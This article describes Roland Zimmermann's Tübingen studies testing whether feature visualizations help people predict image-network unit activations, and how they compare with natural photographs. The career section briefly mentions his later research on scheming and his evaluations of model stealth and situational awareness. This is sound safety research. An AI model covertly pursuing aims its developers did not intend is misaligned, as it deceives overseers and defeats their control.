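# Roland Zimmermann's human studies of whether interpretability methods help people

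## Roland Zimmermann and the case for testing interpretability on people

Roland S. Zimmermann is a machine learning researcher who, between 2020 and 2024, studied with colleagues in Tübingen, Germany, whether the usual ways of explaining an image-recognition network help people understand it. This is a question in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside a trained neural network. Researchers often take a network apart into thousands of small components and illustrate each one with pictures. These are either photographs to which the component responds strongly or synthetic images that a computer has optimized to make it respond as strongly as possible. Zimmermann and his co-authors showed people such pictures and then tested whether they could predict the component's response to new images. The synthetic images helped, but they had no clear advantage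 over photographs, which often helped more. Components of large, recent networks were no easier to predict than those of a network almost a decade older. Two papers published in 2024 presented methods that need no human participants. One introduced an automated substitute for the human judges, and the other checked how far the synthetic images can be relied on.

### Career and credit

Zimmermann has a background in physics and computer science. The Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* lists posts in a biomedical physics group at its Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization and in the Robust Machine Learning group at its Institute for Intelligent Systems. A bibliographic database entry, *Roland S. Zimmermann*, lists the University of Göttingen and Volkswagen as former affiliations, and at least 24 papers between 2019 and 2025. One early paper is about reconstructing waves of excitation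 in the heart from incomplete data. Several others are about making image classifiers more robust to corrupted images.

Zimmermann took his doctorate at Tübingen with the thesis *Understanding machine perception* (2024). According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, his doctorate covered interpretability, robustness and learning theory. His supervisor was Wieland Brendel. According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Brendel trained in physics and computational neuroscience and moved to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems as a group leader in May 2022.

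As of mid-2026, Zimmermann is a senior research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team. Shah and Farquhar (2026), two of the team's leaders, describe it in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. Zimmermann studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. He helped build the tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), which check whether a model has the reasoning abilities that scheming would require.

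The interpretability studies were joint work, and the papers' contribution statements describe each person's role. Judy Borowski, also a doctoral student at Tübingen, led the first two. Brendel had the idea of testing whether people can predict what happens inside a network, and the first results appeared in Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Comments from reviewers and audiences on that paper prompted the second, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Thomas Wallis, a vision scientist, had the first idea for its experiment, and Zimmermann led the work of programming and running it. His name comes before Borowski's on the paper because of a coin flip. Borowski included both studies in her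 doctoral thesis, *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics* (2022).

Zimmermann led the two later projects. Thomas Klein contributed equally to the first, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), which compared nine networks. For the second, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), David Klindt initiated the automated score and proposed building it on measures of image similarity, and Zimmermann ran all the experiments. Robert Geirhos is the first author of the remaining paper, *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, and Zimmermann is the second.

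### Units and the pictures that explain them

Most of the networks in these studies are convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. A convolutional layer slides many small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel or activation map, that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. The Tübingen group averages that grid and treats the whole channel as one unit. If $A_{ij}(x)$ is the response at position $(i,j)$ to an image $x$, and the grid has $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the unit's activation is

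$$a(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}(x).$$

A high value means a strong response somewhere in the image, or a moderate one over much of it. The network in the first two studies, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), has roughly seven thousand such units.

The easiest way to find out what activates a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, called its natural exemplars. The usual collection is ImageNet, a standard set of more than a million labelled photographs. The weakness of natural exemplars is that features often appear together in photographs. If all the top images show dogs' faces, the unit may be responding to the face or only to the eyes, and more photographs of dogs will not settle which, because faces and eyes rarely appear separately.

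Feature visualization was supposed to settle it. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the technique in 2009, and Chris Olah and colleagues published the version that the Tübingen group tested in 2017. The computer starts from an image of random noise and works out, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the unit's activation. It changes all the pixels a little in the helpful direction, and repeats. In symbols, each step is

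$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x\big[a(x_t) - \lambda R(x_t)\big],$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and $R$ is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, on images with unwanted properties. The network itself stays fixed throughout; only the image changes. Since the result need not resemble any photograph, it could in principle show an eye without a face around it, and so isolate what causes the response.

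The penalty is needed because plain gradient ascent produces images that look like noise to people, even when they excite the unit strongly. Researchers therefore regularize the process by penalizing unnatural-looking images, or by randomly shifting and rotating the image between steps so that fragile pixel patterns do not survive. They can also add a term that makes a set of images differ from one another, so that the set shows different things the unit responds to. These techniques make the images easier to interpret, but the images then reflect the engineers' preferences as well as the unit's responses. Borowski and colleagues call feature visualizations "equal parts art and engineering as they are science". Better regularization would not remove a second concern, which is that a feature visualization shows what excites the unit most but reveals little about how it responds to other images.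 Some other feature might reliably drive the unit to 70% of its maximum and never appear in the visualization.

A polysemantic unit responds strongly to several unrelated things, so a picture of any one of them misrepresents the unit. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express activations as many rarely active features, hoping that each feature will stand for one thing. The results have been mixed. Shah and Farquhar report that Zimmermann's present team moved most of its interpretability effort away from sparse autoencoders after mainly negative results when it tried to use them.

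The Tübingen experiments on people test units without any such re-expression. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that this assumes single units are a sensible place to look for features, as opposed to patterns spread over many units. They argue only that the approach cannot be entirely misguided, because people do better than chance at predicting how single units respond, though this does not rule out other ways in which a network might encode what it has learned.

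### Why test on people

The argument for human experiments begins with the purpose of interpretability. Zimmermann and colleagues call the goal of understanding a network "inherently human-centric", meaning that whatever tools researchers use, some person should end up understanding the network better. This is a fair premise for anything offered as an explanation, though it does not cover every use of a network's internals. DeepMind's safeguards against misuse, for example, include probes, which are small classifiers run on a model's activations, and a probe can be useful without giving anyone insight. In this debate, a feature visualization's only use is as a picture for people to look at, so it fails if they learn nothing from it.

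A person who understands a unit should be able to predict how it will respond to an image they have not seen. Borowski and colleagues credit this kind of test to Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who in 2017 proposed "forward simulation", in which people are given an input and an explanation and guess the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim also described a counterfactual version, in which people say what change to the input would change the output. The 2021 experiment is a simplified form of the counterfactual version. In it, Zimmermann and colleagues reason that someone who knows what causes a response can predict the effect of an intervention, such as covering part of the image.

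When people use an explanation to predict how a unit responds, a poor score is stronger evidence against the explanation than a good score is in its favour. Someone who cannot predict the unit at all, even in easy cases, has not understood it. A good score may reflect understanding, but people can also get one by matching colours and textures without forming any idea of what the unit does.

Researchers need experiments, rather than just their own judgment of the pictures, mainly because a picture can look meaningful and still be uninformative, and the people judging it have often chosen it. Published feature visualizations tend to be hand-picked, and the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte asked in 2015 how representative they were. Impressions also vary greatly from person to person, as Borowski and colleagues found when they asked participants how intuitive the synthetic images were. Matthew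 Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued in 2020 that interpretability research relied too heavily on intuition and needed hypotheses that an experiment could refute. All four studies led by Borowski or Zimmermann cite them.

Olah's group has defended a different approach, modelled on natural science, in which researchers study one network at length and make falsifiable claims about it. Those claims can be true even if the pictures in the paper teach most readers very little. Another alternative, far cheaper than running human studies, is to score explanations with a formula. Borowski and her co-authors were wary of this because Felix Biessmann and Dionysius Refiano had found in 2019 that measures computed without human judgment did not agree with how people ranked explanations. Zimmermann's later automated score addresses the same worry, since he and his co-authors checked it against human responses.

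An experiment of this kind also needs a baseline, because nobody has an absolute scale for how good an explanation is. One baseline is no explanation at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still uses this baseline. It defines the usefulness of an explanation as the probability that people predict the model correctly with the explanation minus the probability that they do so without it.

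The Tübingen group added a harder test by comparing feature visualization with natural exemplars. Anyone with a dataset can find these by sorting images by activation, so a method that takes careful optimization and tuning should beat them. Feature visualization could therefore help people somewhat and still fail the test.

Borowski and colleagues concede that forward simulation is "only one specific way" to measure how informative an explanation is, and that their results don't cover other uses, such as comparing two networks. The 2026 survey lists a separate measure for one such use, helping people find and repair a model's errors. A method could do poorly at prediction and still be useful for finding and repairing errors, or the reverse.

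### How to read a forced-choice score

All the experiments on people use a two-alternative forced choice, a standard design in psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. A participant sees a set of reference images, which serve as the explanation of one unit, and two query images. They must pick the query image that activates the unit more strongly, and they rate their confidence on a three-point scale. They need no knowledge of neural networks, and the 2021 instructions referred only to images that a machine "favored". For one easy unit in that experiment, the reference images appear to share a yellow-and-black pattern, and the participant only has to find the query image that still shows it. For a hard unit, neither the reference images nor the query images make clear what the unit responds to.

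The forced choice has two advantages over asking people to rate an explanation. Each answer can be marked right or wrong by checking the network's actual activations, and guessing has a known expected score of 50%. A unit's human interpretability score is the share of choices people get right.

Because guessing already earns 50%, the scores look better than they are. A simple guessing model, which is not part of the authors' own analysis, makes this concrete. Suppose a person knows the answer on a share $k$ of the trials and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right. Their accuracy is then

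$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2p - 1.$$

If people either know the answer or guess between two options, someone who scores 80% knew the answer on 60% of trials, and someone who scores 65% knew it on 30%. A ten-point difference in accuracy between two methods therefore means a twenty-point difference in how often people knew the answer. This model is crude, since people often have a hunch between knowing and guessing, but it shows why 80% shouldn't be read as "understood four fifths of the time".

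The formula also assumes that a person without an explanation would score 50%, which can be wrong. Covering the most prominent object in a photograph is likely to lower a unit's activation, whatever the unit is, and in the 2021 experiment people who saw no reference images beat chance. If $g$ is people's accuracy without the explanation, the same reasoning gives $k = (p-g)/(1-g)$. With $g$ at 60%, a score of 80% gives a $k$ of only 50%.

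A score also depends on the choice of query images. The experimenters usually took them from the extreme ends of a unit's range, pairing an image that activates the unit about as strongly as any photograph can with one that activates it least. They did this to test every explanation under the most favorable conditions, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to a typical case. Scores for single units are also noisy. In the 2023 study, about 30 people judged each unit, so a unit with a true score of 80% has a 95% margin of sampling error of roughly 14 percentage points either way. Most of the group's conclusions rest on averages over many units, which are much less noisy.

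## Two experiments on whether feature visualizations help people

### The claim that synthetic images show causes

Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert argued for synthetic images over photographs in *Feature Visualization* (2017). They wrote that optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". If the photographs that most strongly activate a unit all show dogs' faces, a synthetic image should therefore reveal whether the eyes alone are enough to activate it.

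Olah and his co-authors credited dataset photographs with a "big advantage" in variety, since a researcher can look at images that activate a unit weakly or moderately as well as those that activate it most strongly. In one of their cases, a single synthetic image with eyes and downward curves suggested that a unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of synthetic images, some without eyes, pointed to fur texture instead. The photographs were broadly consistent with this, and one of them showed a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

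They also described a trade-off in how strongly to regularize the images. Lightly regularized images avoid misleading correlations but are less like the inputs a network normally receives. Stronger regularization makes the images more realistic but risks bringing the correlations back. They believed researchers could learn something about causes from synthetic images that photographs don't show, but nobody had measured whether people actually learned it.

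### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues first tested whether the synthetic images help people predict a unit's response at all. In a typical trial, the two photographs to choose between appeared in the middle of the screen. Nine reference images that strongly activate a GoogLeNet unit appeared on one side, and nine that activate it as little as possible appeared on the other. Participants had no time limit and saw the right answer after each choice. The reference images were synthetic in some blocks of trials (an optimizer can minimize a unit's activation as well as maximize it) and natural exemplars in others, and some blocks had no reference images.

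Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in Experiment I, which covered 45 units from nine layers. They chose correctly on 82% (±4) of trials with synthetic images and 92% (±2) with natural images. Without reference images, they were close to chance. With natural images, they were also very confident much more often, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. Under the simple guessing model, they knew the answer on 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with natural images. The researchers were surprised that natural images helped more.

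Experiment II used 80 units and had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople. In the condition that repeated Experiment I's design, the gap was wider, at 72% for synthetic images and 91% for natural ones. Experts did not do significantly better than laypeople, but the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

Experiment II also varied the presentation. Participants saw either one or nine strongly activating images, with or without their weakly activating counterparts. Some participants in Experiment I had said that the weakly activating images let them choose between the two photographs by elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) later examined this weakness in a control experiment. But people scored higher with natural images than with synthetic ones in all four arrangements, including the two without weakly activating images. With a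 single strongly activating image and nothing else, they scored 73% when it was a photograph and 64% when it was synthetic. Elimination may have raised the scores, but it can't explain all of the difference between natural and synthetic images.

Experiment I also tested whether published visualizations look good because researchers choose the best ones. Nine of its 45 units were hand-picked for being easy to interpret, mostly from the selection in Olah's article. People did slightly better on these units. The gain was not significant for synthetic or natural images separately, but it was when Borowski and colleagues pooled the two ($p = 0.035$), so hand-picking probably has some effect. That effect is too small to explain the difference between photographs and synthetic images, which also appeared for the hand-picked units.

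Results for some units differed sharply from the average. For one unit, only four of ten people chose correctly with synthetic images, but nine did with photographs. For another unit, the numbers were reversed. Borowski and colleagues looked closely at the images for individual units and admitted that they were often surprised people had chosen correctly and could not identify why they had.

The main result held up in a larger sample. Before their follow-up study, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated a shortened version of the experiment online with 260 crowdworkers. Half saw synthetic images and scored 65%, while the other half saw photographs and scored 84%. The researchers had chosen a sample size that gave them a good chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original, and the effect they found was larger than that.

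### Did the photographs have an unfair advantage?

An obvious objection is that the test photographs resemble the reference photographs, since both come from the top of the same ranking. Participants who see reference photographs can look for a likeness between photographs, while those who see synthetic references have to match a strange-looking picture to an ordinary one.

Borowski and colleagues reply that natural images are the right test because explanations are mainly meant to show how a unit behaves on natural inputs. They add that advocates of feature visualization consider it a strength that the method isn't bound by the limits of real photographs, because this is supposed to let it show more precisely what a unit responds to. If so, the extra precision should have helped people with real photographs too, but it didn't.

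The reply is convincing about practical use. Someone who wants to know which photographs will activate a unit should look at other photographs that do. It is a weaker answer to Olah's claim about causes, because the task rarely requires participants to separate a cause from a correlate. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. A participant who wrongly believes it responds to whole faces will still choose the photograph of a dog over the photograph of a building and be marked correct. Participants could therefore score higher with natural exemplars while being misled in the way Olah and his co-authors described.

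The synthetic images also activated their units roughly ten times as strongly as the best photographs did, a difference the experiment couldn't remove. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimization early, at the level that photographs reach, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. The synthetic images that people can make sense of therefore show a unit in a state that no photograph in the dataset produces. This may be partly why they are a poor guide to how units respond to photographs, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

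### Covering part of a photograph

In the follow-up, Zimmermann and colleagues tested causal understanding directly by asking people to predict how covering part of a photograph would affect a unit's activation. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes should expect a patch over the eyes to lower its activation more than a patch over the muzzle, while someone who knows only that it responds to dogs has no basis for choosing between them.

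To make a trial, the researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and tried covering part of it with a 90-by-90-pixel square in every possible position. The square hid about 16% of the picture and had the average colour of the pixels beneath it. They kept the two copies with the highest and lowest activation. Participants saw the original photograph and both copies, and chose the copy that activates the unit more.

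Five separate groups of fifty crowdworkers each took part in one condition. One group saw nine synthetic images, and another saw nine natural exemplars. A third saw five natural and four synthetic images together, since researchers often use the two side by side. The fourth saw natural exemplars that were blurred except for the patch that mattered most to the unit, which should have made the cause easier to spot. The last group saw no reference images. Because the groups were separate, other researchers could later add a new kind of visualization without repeating the existing conditions.

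Crowdworkers sometimes click through a task without reading it, so Zimmermann and colleagues set five checks before collecting data. Participants given reference images had to get a whole block of practice trials right within five attempts. Everyone had to answer at least two of three obvious trials correctly, spend a minimum amount of time on the instructions, finish the experiment neither too quickly nor too slowly, and avoid choosing the same side every time. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who failed a check and offered their place to someone else.

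People with synthetic images chose correctly 68% of the time. The body of the paper, which reports the crowdworkers separately, gives 67%. The three groups with other kinds of reference images scored between 66% and 67%. People with no reference images scored 60%, the only score that differed significantly from the rest. The two lead authors also did every trial. They had designed the task and saw the same photographs repeatedly, yet they scored only one to six percentage points higher than the crowdworkers.

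Under the guessing model, a score of 60% means participants knew the answer on 20% of trials, and 68% means they knew it on 36%. If the baseline is 60% instead of chance, the synthetic images supplied the answer on $(0.68 - 0.60)/(1 - 0.60)$, or one fifth, of the trials. This benefit is real but small for a method that is supposed to isolate causes.

People could have got some of the answers right without knowing anything about the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues tried several simple rules, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered. That rule scored 63%, and so did choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer part of the picture. The main-object figure is the average of the separate scores for the three authors who labelled the objects. A majority vote among them would have raised it to 70%, slightly above what people achieved with any kind of reference image.

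### How much the occlusion result can bear

The photographs' large lead disappeared in the occlusion task. Part of that lead may have come from the resemblance between reference and test photographs, as the objection supposes, since resemblance helps much less when the choice is between two copies of the same picture. Or the occlusion task may have been too hard for any set of images to do much better than the others. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but under either one, the synthetic images didn't show the advantage that Olah and his co-authors claimed for them in the task where it should have been easiest to see.

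Synthetic images could still be better or worse than photographs by five or six points, because the margins of error on the group averages were three to five points. The lead authors' scores also don't show how well a person could possibly do. These authors knew the task thoroughly, but they had to learn about each unit from the same pictures as everyone else. Someone who knew what a unit responds to might have scored far higher.

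The squares also limited performance. A square of fixed size can't cover an eye without covering some of the face around it, and for some photographs the two copies differed little in how strongly they activated the unit. People tended to do better when the difference was larger. Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether the squares had made the photographs completely unfamiliar to the network. For 97.8% of images, the network's five most likely labels before and after covering had at least one label in common. This is a lenient standard, but it makes severe distortion unlikely.

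These results cover 18 units of one network and one visualization method. Accuracy varied widely between units. It was at or slightly above chance for most, much higher for a few, and clearly below chance for one. The unit affected accuracy more than the kind of reference image did. People who saw synthetic images agreed relatively little about which copy to choose. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people draw more consistent information from natural images because those are more familiar.

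The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Mechanistic Interpretability* page, which describes the work of Brendel's group, says the overall finding is that feature visualization conveys no more information to people than simple baselines. This is accurate if the baselines are photographs. But in both studies, people did better with synthetic images than with no images, and in the earlier study they did much better.

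### Matching tests and newer visualizations

Wichmann, Brendel and Klein (2023) ran a later experiment in Tübingen, without Zimmermann. In *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, they asked people to match five sets of natural exemplars with the feature visualizations of the same units, rather than make predictions about new images. They intended this to give an upper bound on how much the visualizations can explain. If a synthetic image shows what a unit responds to, a person should at least recognize the same thing in the photographs that activate the unit most. They concluded that the visualizations do not sufficiently explain the units.

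Defenders of feature visualization can answer that it was always meant to be used alongside photographs, as Olah and his co-authors used it in the dog fur case. In the occlusion study, people in the mixed condition, who saw both kinds of image, did no better than people who saw only one kind, which is some evidence against this defense. But they saw a fixed set of nine pictures. Neither study tested whether feature visualization helps a researcher who forms a hypothesis from a synthetic image and then searches thousands of photographs for counterexamples.

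The other possible answer is that newer methods work better than the 2017 one. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a technique called MACO. Any image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. MACO holds the strengths at their average over natural photographs and optimizes only the positions, which people rely on more when they recognize objects. This keeps out the fine-grained noise that spoils visualizations of newer networks.

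Fel and colleagues tested MACO with an adapted version of the occlusion task on two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design. Their pilot study showed how much the no-image condition matters. When the squares were placed as Zimmermann and colleagues had placed them, people who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time, because the less harmful square often covered only background. Fel and colleagues therefore moved that square onto a different object or another part of the same one.

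The main experiment used data from 174 people. MACO images roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with no images, and MACO images without the mask that hides unimportant regions multiplied the odds by about two and a half. Both versions also helped more than images made by the 2017 method, which were not significantly better than no images.

This is good evidence that the choice of method matters, but Fel and colleagues included no natural exemplars, so it doesn't show that the newer images beat photographs. They also tested only units in the output layer, each of which stands for a named class such as broccoli or cowboy boots. A participant who recognizes broccoli in the visualization knows which part of the photograph to look for. The units in the Tübingen studies lie inside the network and often have no such name. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which also describes the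 MACO experiment, cautions against testing neuron by neuron, as the original study did, because single neurons may not be the right things to explain.

Other researchers have made synthetic images even more like photographs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes image patches that strongly activate a unit and optimizes a new image to produce a similar spread of activations in the network's earlier layers, rather than maximizing the unit's activation. Because this could also copy irrelevant background, such as the grass behind an animal, the method gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response. Görgün and colleagues report that people found the results more understandable than earlier visualizations. Olah's trade-off applies here because an image based on the statistics of real photographs may inherit their misleading correlations, and the method's success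 depends on how well the weighting removes them.

The tests have changed as well. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) show people a feature visualization and maps of the important regions, then ask them to predict where in a new image the feature will activate. People can't succeed just by recognizing the right kind of photograph, because they have to point to a location, and the experimenters don't have to cover any part of the image with a square.

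## Comparing nine vision models with human participants

Both earlier experiments used GoogLeNet, which was nearly a decade old by 2023. Vision networks had since become much larger and more accurate, and Zimmermann and colleagues wanted to know whether the units in newer networks were also easier to understand.

There were reasons to expect so. Networks that learn from more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on the same features people do. When a network has more features to represent than units, it has to spread them over shared units, which researchers call superposition. Single units then become polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different features. A larger network might have enough units to give each feature its own.

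### Nine networks, 84 units each

The nine networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million. Both had learned from ImageNet's million or so photographs, as had ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and the vision transformer ViT-B. Two more networks were versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained with CLIP, a method in which a network learns to match images with their captions, using 400 million image-caption pairs. The ninth was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which exposes a network to images altered to fool it. Earlier work had suggested that this improves feature visualizations.

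These networks cover a thirteenfold range in size. The largest vision model at the time had 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B, but its developers had not released it. Zimmermann and colleagues thought that testing more models was unlikely to change the findings much, but this is an extrapolation. The CLIP comparisons also don't isolate the effect of more data, because CLIP changes the training task as well as the amount of data.

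For each network, the researchers picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that later layers, which usually have more units, would not dominate the sample. Zimmermann and colleagues explain in an appendix that they considered a gap of ten percentage points between two networks large enough to matter in practice, and calculated that they needed about 86 units per network to detect it reliably. They used 84 so that the number of participants would be a whole number.

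Participants made the same choice between two photographs as in the 2020 experiment. In the natural condition, the strongly activating references came from the unit's top 180 photographs in ImageNet's training set, and the correct answer came from the next 20. Each unit appeared in ten different trials, and three people answered each trial, giving 30 answers per unit.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had at least 2,000 approved jobs and a 99% approval rate. The researchers screened them with the same kinds of checks as in the occlusion study, such as rejecting anyone who missed more than one of five obvious trials. They kept recruiting until 63 people had passed for each network and each kind of reference image.

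Engineers had tuned the usual settings for making synthetic images to GoogLeNet, so using them for every network would have favoured it. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues instead searched for the most varied set of synthetic images that still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. They found no method they trusted for vision transformers, so only seven of the nine networks have scores for synthetic images.

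### About 80% for every network

With natural exemplars, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and the newer designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, scored below GoogLeNet. The networks' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to understand from natural exemplars, and they seemed somewhat harder to understand from synthetic images. Networks that made more human-like decisions were also no easier to understand.

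People did better with photographs than with synthetic images for all seven networks that had both. Adversarial training made a difference, since people scored significantly higher with the robust ResNet-50's synthetic images than with any other network's except GoogLeNet's. Photographs still helped them far more. With photographs, people's confident answers were right more often than their hesitant ones for almost every network, but with synthetic images this was true for two networks at most.

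Scores varied far more between units within a network than between networks. A unit's depth mattered mainly for the two CLIP models, in which people found later layers easier to interpret. The correlation between a layer's position and its score was 0.64 for the CLIP ViT and 0.39 for the CLIP ResNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret at the expense of earlier ones. If so, an average over the whole network would hide the effect.

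### Photographs from further down the ranking

The 80% figure is for the easiest version of the task, in which both test photographs come from the extremes of the unit's activations. The researchers repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme test photographs. They took the more activating photograph from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations and the less activating one from the matching low percentile. The reference images still came from the extremes.

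Zimmermann and colleagues plot the results but don't give the percentages. With natural exemplars, accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and declined further as the photographs became less extreme. With synthetic images, a small increase in difficulty brought people close to chance. Units that were easy in the original task did not reliably stay easy when the task got harder.

The researchers describe the step to the 99th percentile as small, but it is large in terms of rank. The original test photographs all came from the top 200 of the roughly 1.28 million in ImageNet's training set, whereas nearly 13,000 rank above the 99th percentile. People who had just studied a unit's most activating photographs often failed to pick out one at the 99th percentile, even though it activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do. Since nearly everything a network processes lies below that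 level, people learn something from natural exemplars about a unit's most extreme responses and much less about its ordinary behaviour.

The harder test would be unfair if moderately activating photographs excited a unit for a different reason than the top ones. To check, the researchers plotted the distribution of activations for each of 15 units and found a single smooth peak, with no separate peak at high activations. This is weak evidence that the test was fair, because the 15 units belonged to GoogLeNet, which was not in the harder test, and because a unit that responds strongly to dogs and moderately to cars could also produce a single peak. But if accuracy fell because of units like that, it is still a problem for natural exemplars, because the top photographs would show only the dogs.

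Because of a mistake in the design, only 63 of the 80 units in this comparison were the same at every difficulty level. Analyzing only those 63 gave the same pattern.

### The public dataset

Zimmermann and colleagues released all the responses as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability, or IMI. It covers 767 units and more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed every quality check. The rest are included for development and debugging, and over 10,000 of those failed only because the worker had taken part before. Each response consists of the person's choice, confidence and reaction time. The dataset also includes the test photographs and reference images.

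Zimmermann and colleagues released the data because human testing is expensive. Their study cost about $12,000, and testing every unit in GoogLeNet alone would take more than 200,000 responses and around $25,000. With enough human answers to check against, researchers could develop an automatic measure of interpretability, and perhaps then train networks to score well on it. The team tried two simple predictors: how concentrated a unit's response is within the image, and how rarely the unit responds. Neither had a meaningful relationship with people's scores.

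Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) were early users of the data. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, they tested whether a standard measure of image similarity could predict which photograph people would choose. It predicted their choices moderately well for the early layers of ResNet-50 and worse for the later ones.

### Answering by elimination

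Julien Colin, a researcher at ELLIS Alicante and Brown University, and his colleagues found a flaw in the task. If the weakly activating references all show corn, for example, and one of the two test photographs also shows corn, a participant can choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

To measure how much this helps, Colin's group ran a control experiment, described in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, on two of the nine networks. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the exact middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about it. If the task measured only understanding of what the unit responds to, people should have scored 50%. For ResNet-50, 62 people scored 60.0% (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%), and for ViT-B/32, 46 people scored 53.6% (51.3% to 55.9%). People shown no reference images in the 2020 experiment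 scored close to chance, so the weakly activating images probably account for most of the excess over 50%.

The size of this advantage depends on the network, which makes the original scores hard to compare. ResNet-50 originally scored about 83% and ViT-B/32 about 80%. But ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own, so ViT-B/32 comes out ahead.

The reversal is fragile, however. It depends on subtracting the baseline, which is also how *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines an explanation's usefulness. The guessing model instead divides the gain by the room left for improvement, and gives

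$$\frac{0.83-0.60}{1-0.60} \approx 0.58 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.80-0.536}{1-0.536} \approx 0.57,$$

which is a tie. Sampling error is a problem as well. If each of the four percentages is uncertain by about two points, the difference between the two gains is uncertain by about four, more than the difference itself. The control experiment shows that the original three-point gap meant little, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable network.

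The control may also overstate how much people relied on elimination in the original task, because participants whose other nine images are useless can do little except eliminate. In an earlier study from the same group, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) first repeated the ResNet-50 test with slightly different units and got 78.8%, close to the original result. They then chose weakly activating references from the same kinds of category as the strongly activating ones, to stop participants from simply ruling out the photograph of corn. Accuracy fell only to 76.2%. They caution that this fix seems to have worked only in part, so elimination could have added more than 2.6 points to accuracy.

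How much this weakens the 2023 study's main claim is harder to judge. Zimmermann and colleagues had decided in advance that differences under ten points didn't matter in practice, so they never relied on a three-point gap. But their claim that scale doesn't help rests on raw scores for nine networks, and only two of those have a measured baseline. If GoogLeNet's baseline were ten points higher than ConvNeXt's, equal raw scores would hide a difference big enough to matter by their own standard. Fine rankings of the nine networks are therefore unreliable, and the claim about scale needs support from a test that participants can't solve by elimination.

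### Are single units the right thing to test?

A deeper objection is that the 2023 study may have been wrong to focus on single units. If a network spreads its features over many units, people could fail to understand individual ones even though the features are clear. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and noted that a better explanation method might show that existing networks are already interpretable.

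Colin and Goetschalckx's study tested the objection. For each unit, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activate it most and used a form of matrix factorization to find ten directions in the layer's activations, each a weighted combination of units. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest across those photographs. People then did the same forced-choice task for units and for directions. With the category fix, they scored 85.1% on directions and 76.2% on single units in ResNet-50. In VGG16, an older and less accurate network, they scored 81.5% on directions and 77.1% on single units.

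The two networks were indistinguishable when judged by single units, but ResNet-50 was significantly ahead when judged by directions. Its directions were also spread over more units, as one would expect if it had more superposition. A unit-by-unit test understates the interpretability of networks that mix their features more, so the 2023 result would understate how interpretable newer networks are if they do this. Whether they do is unclear from a comparison of only two networks, especially one that used the same flawed task and found a gap of under four points.

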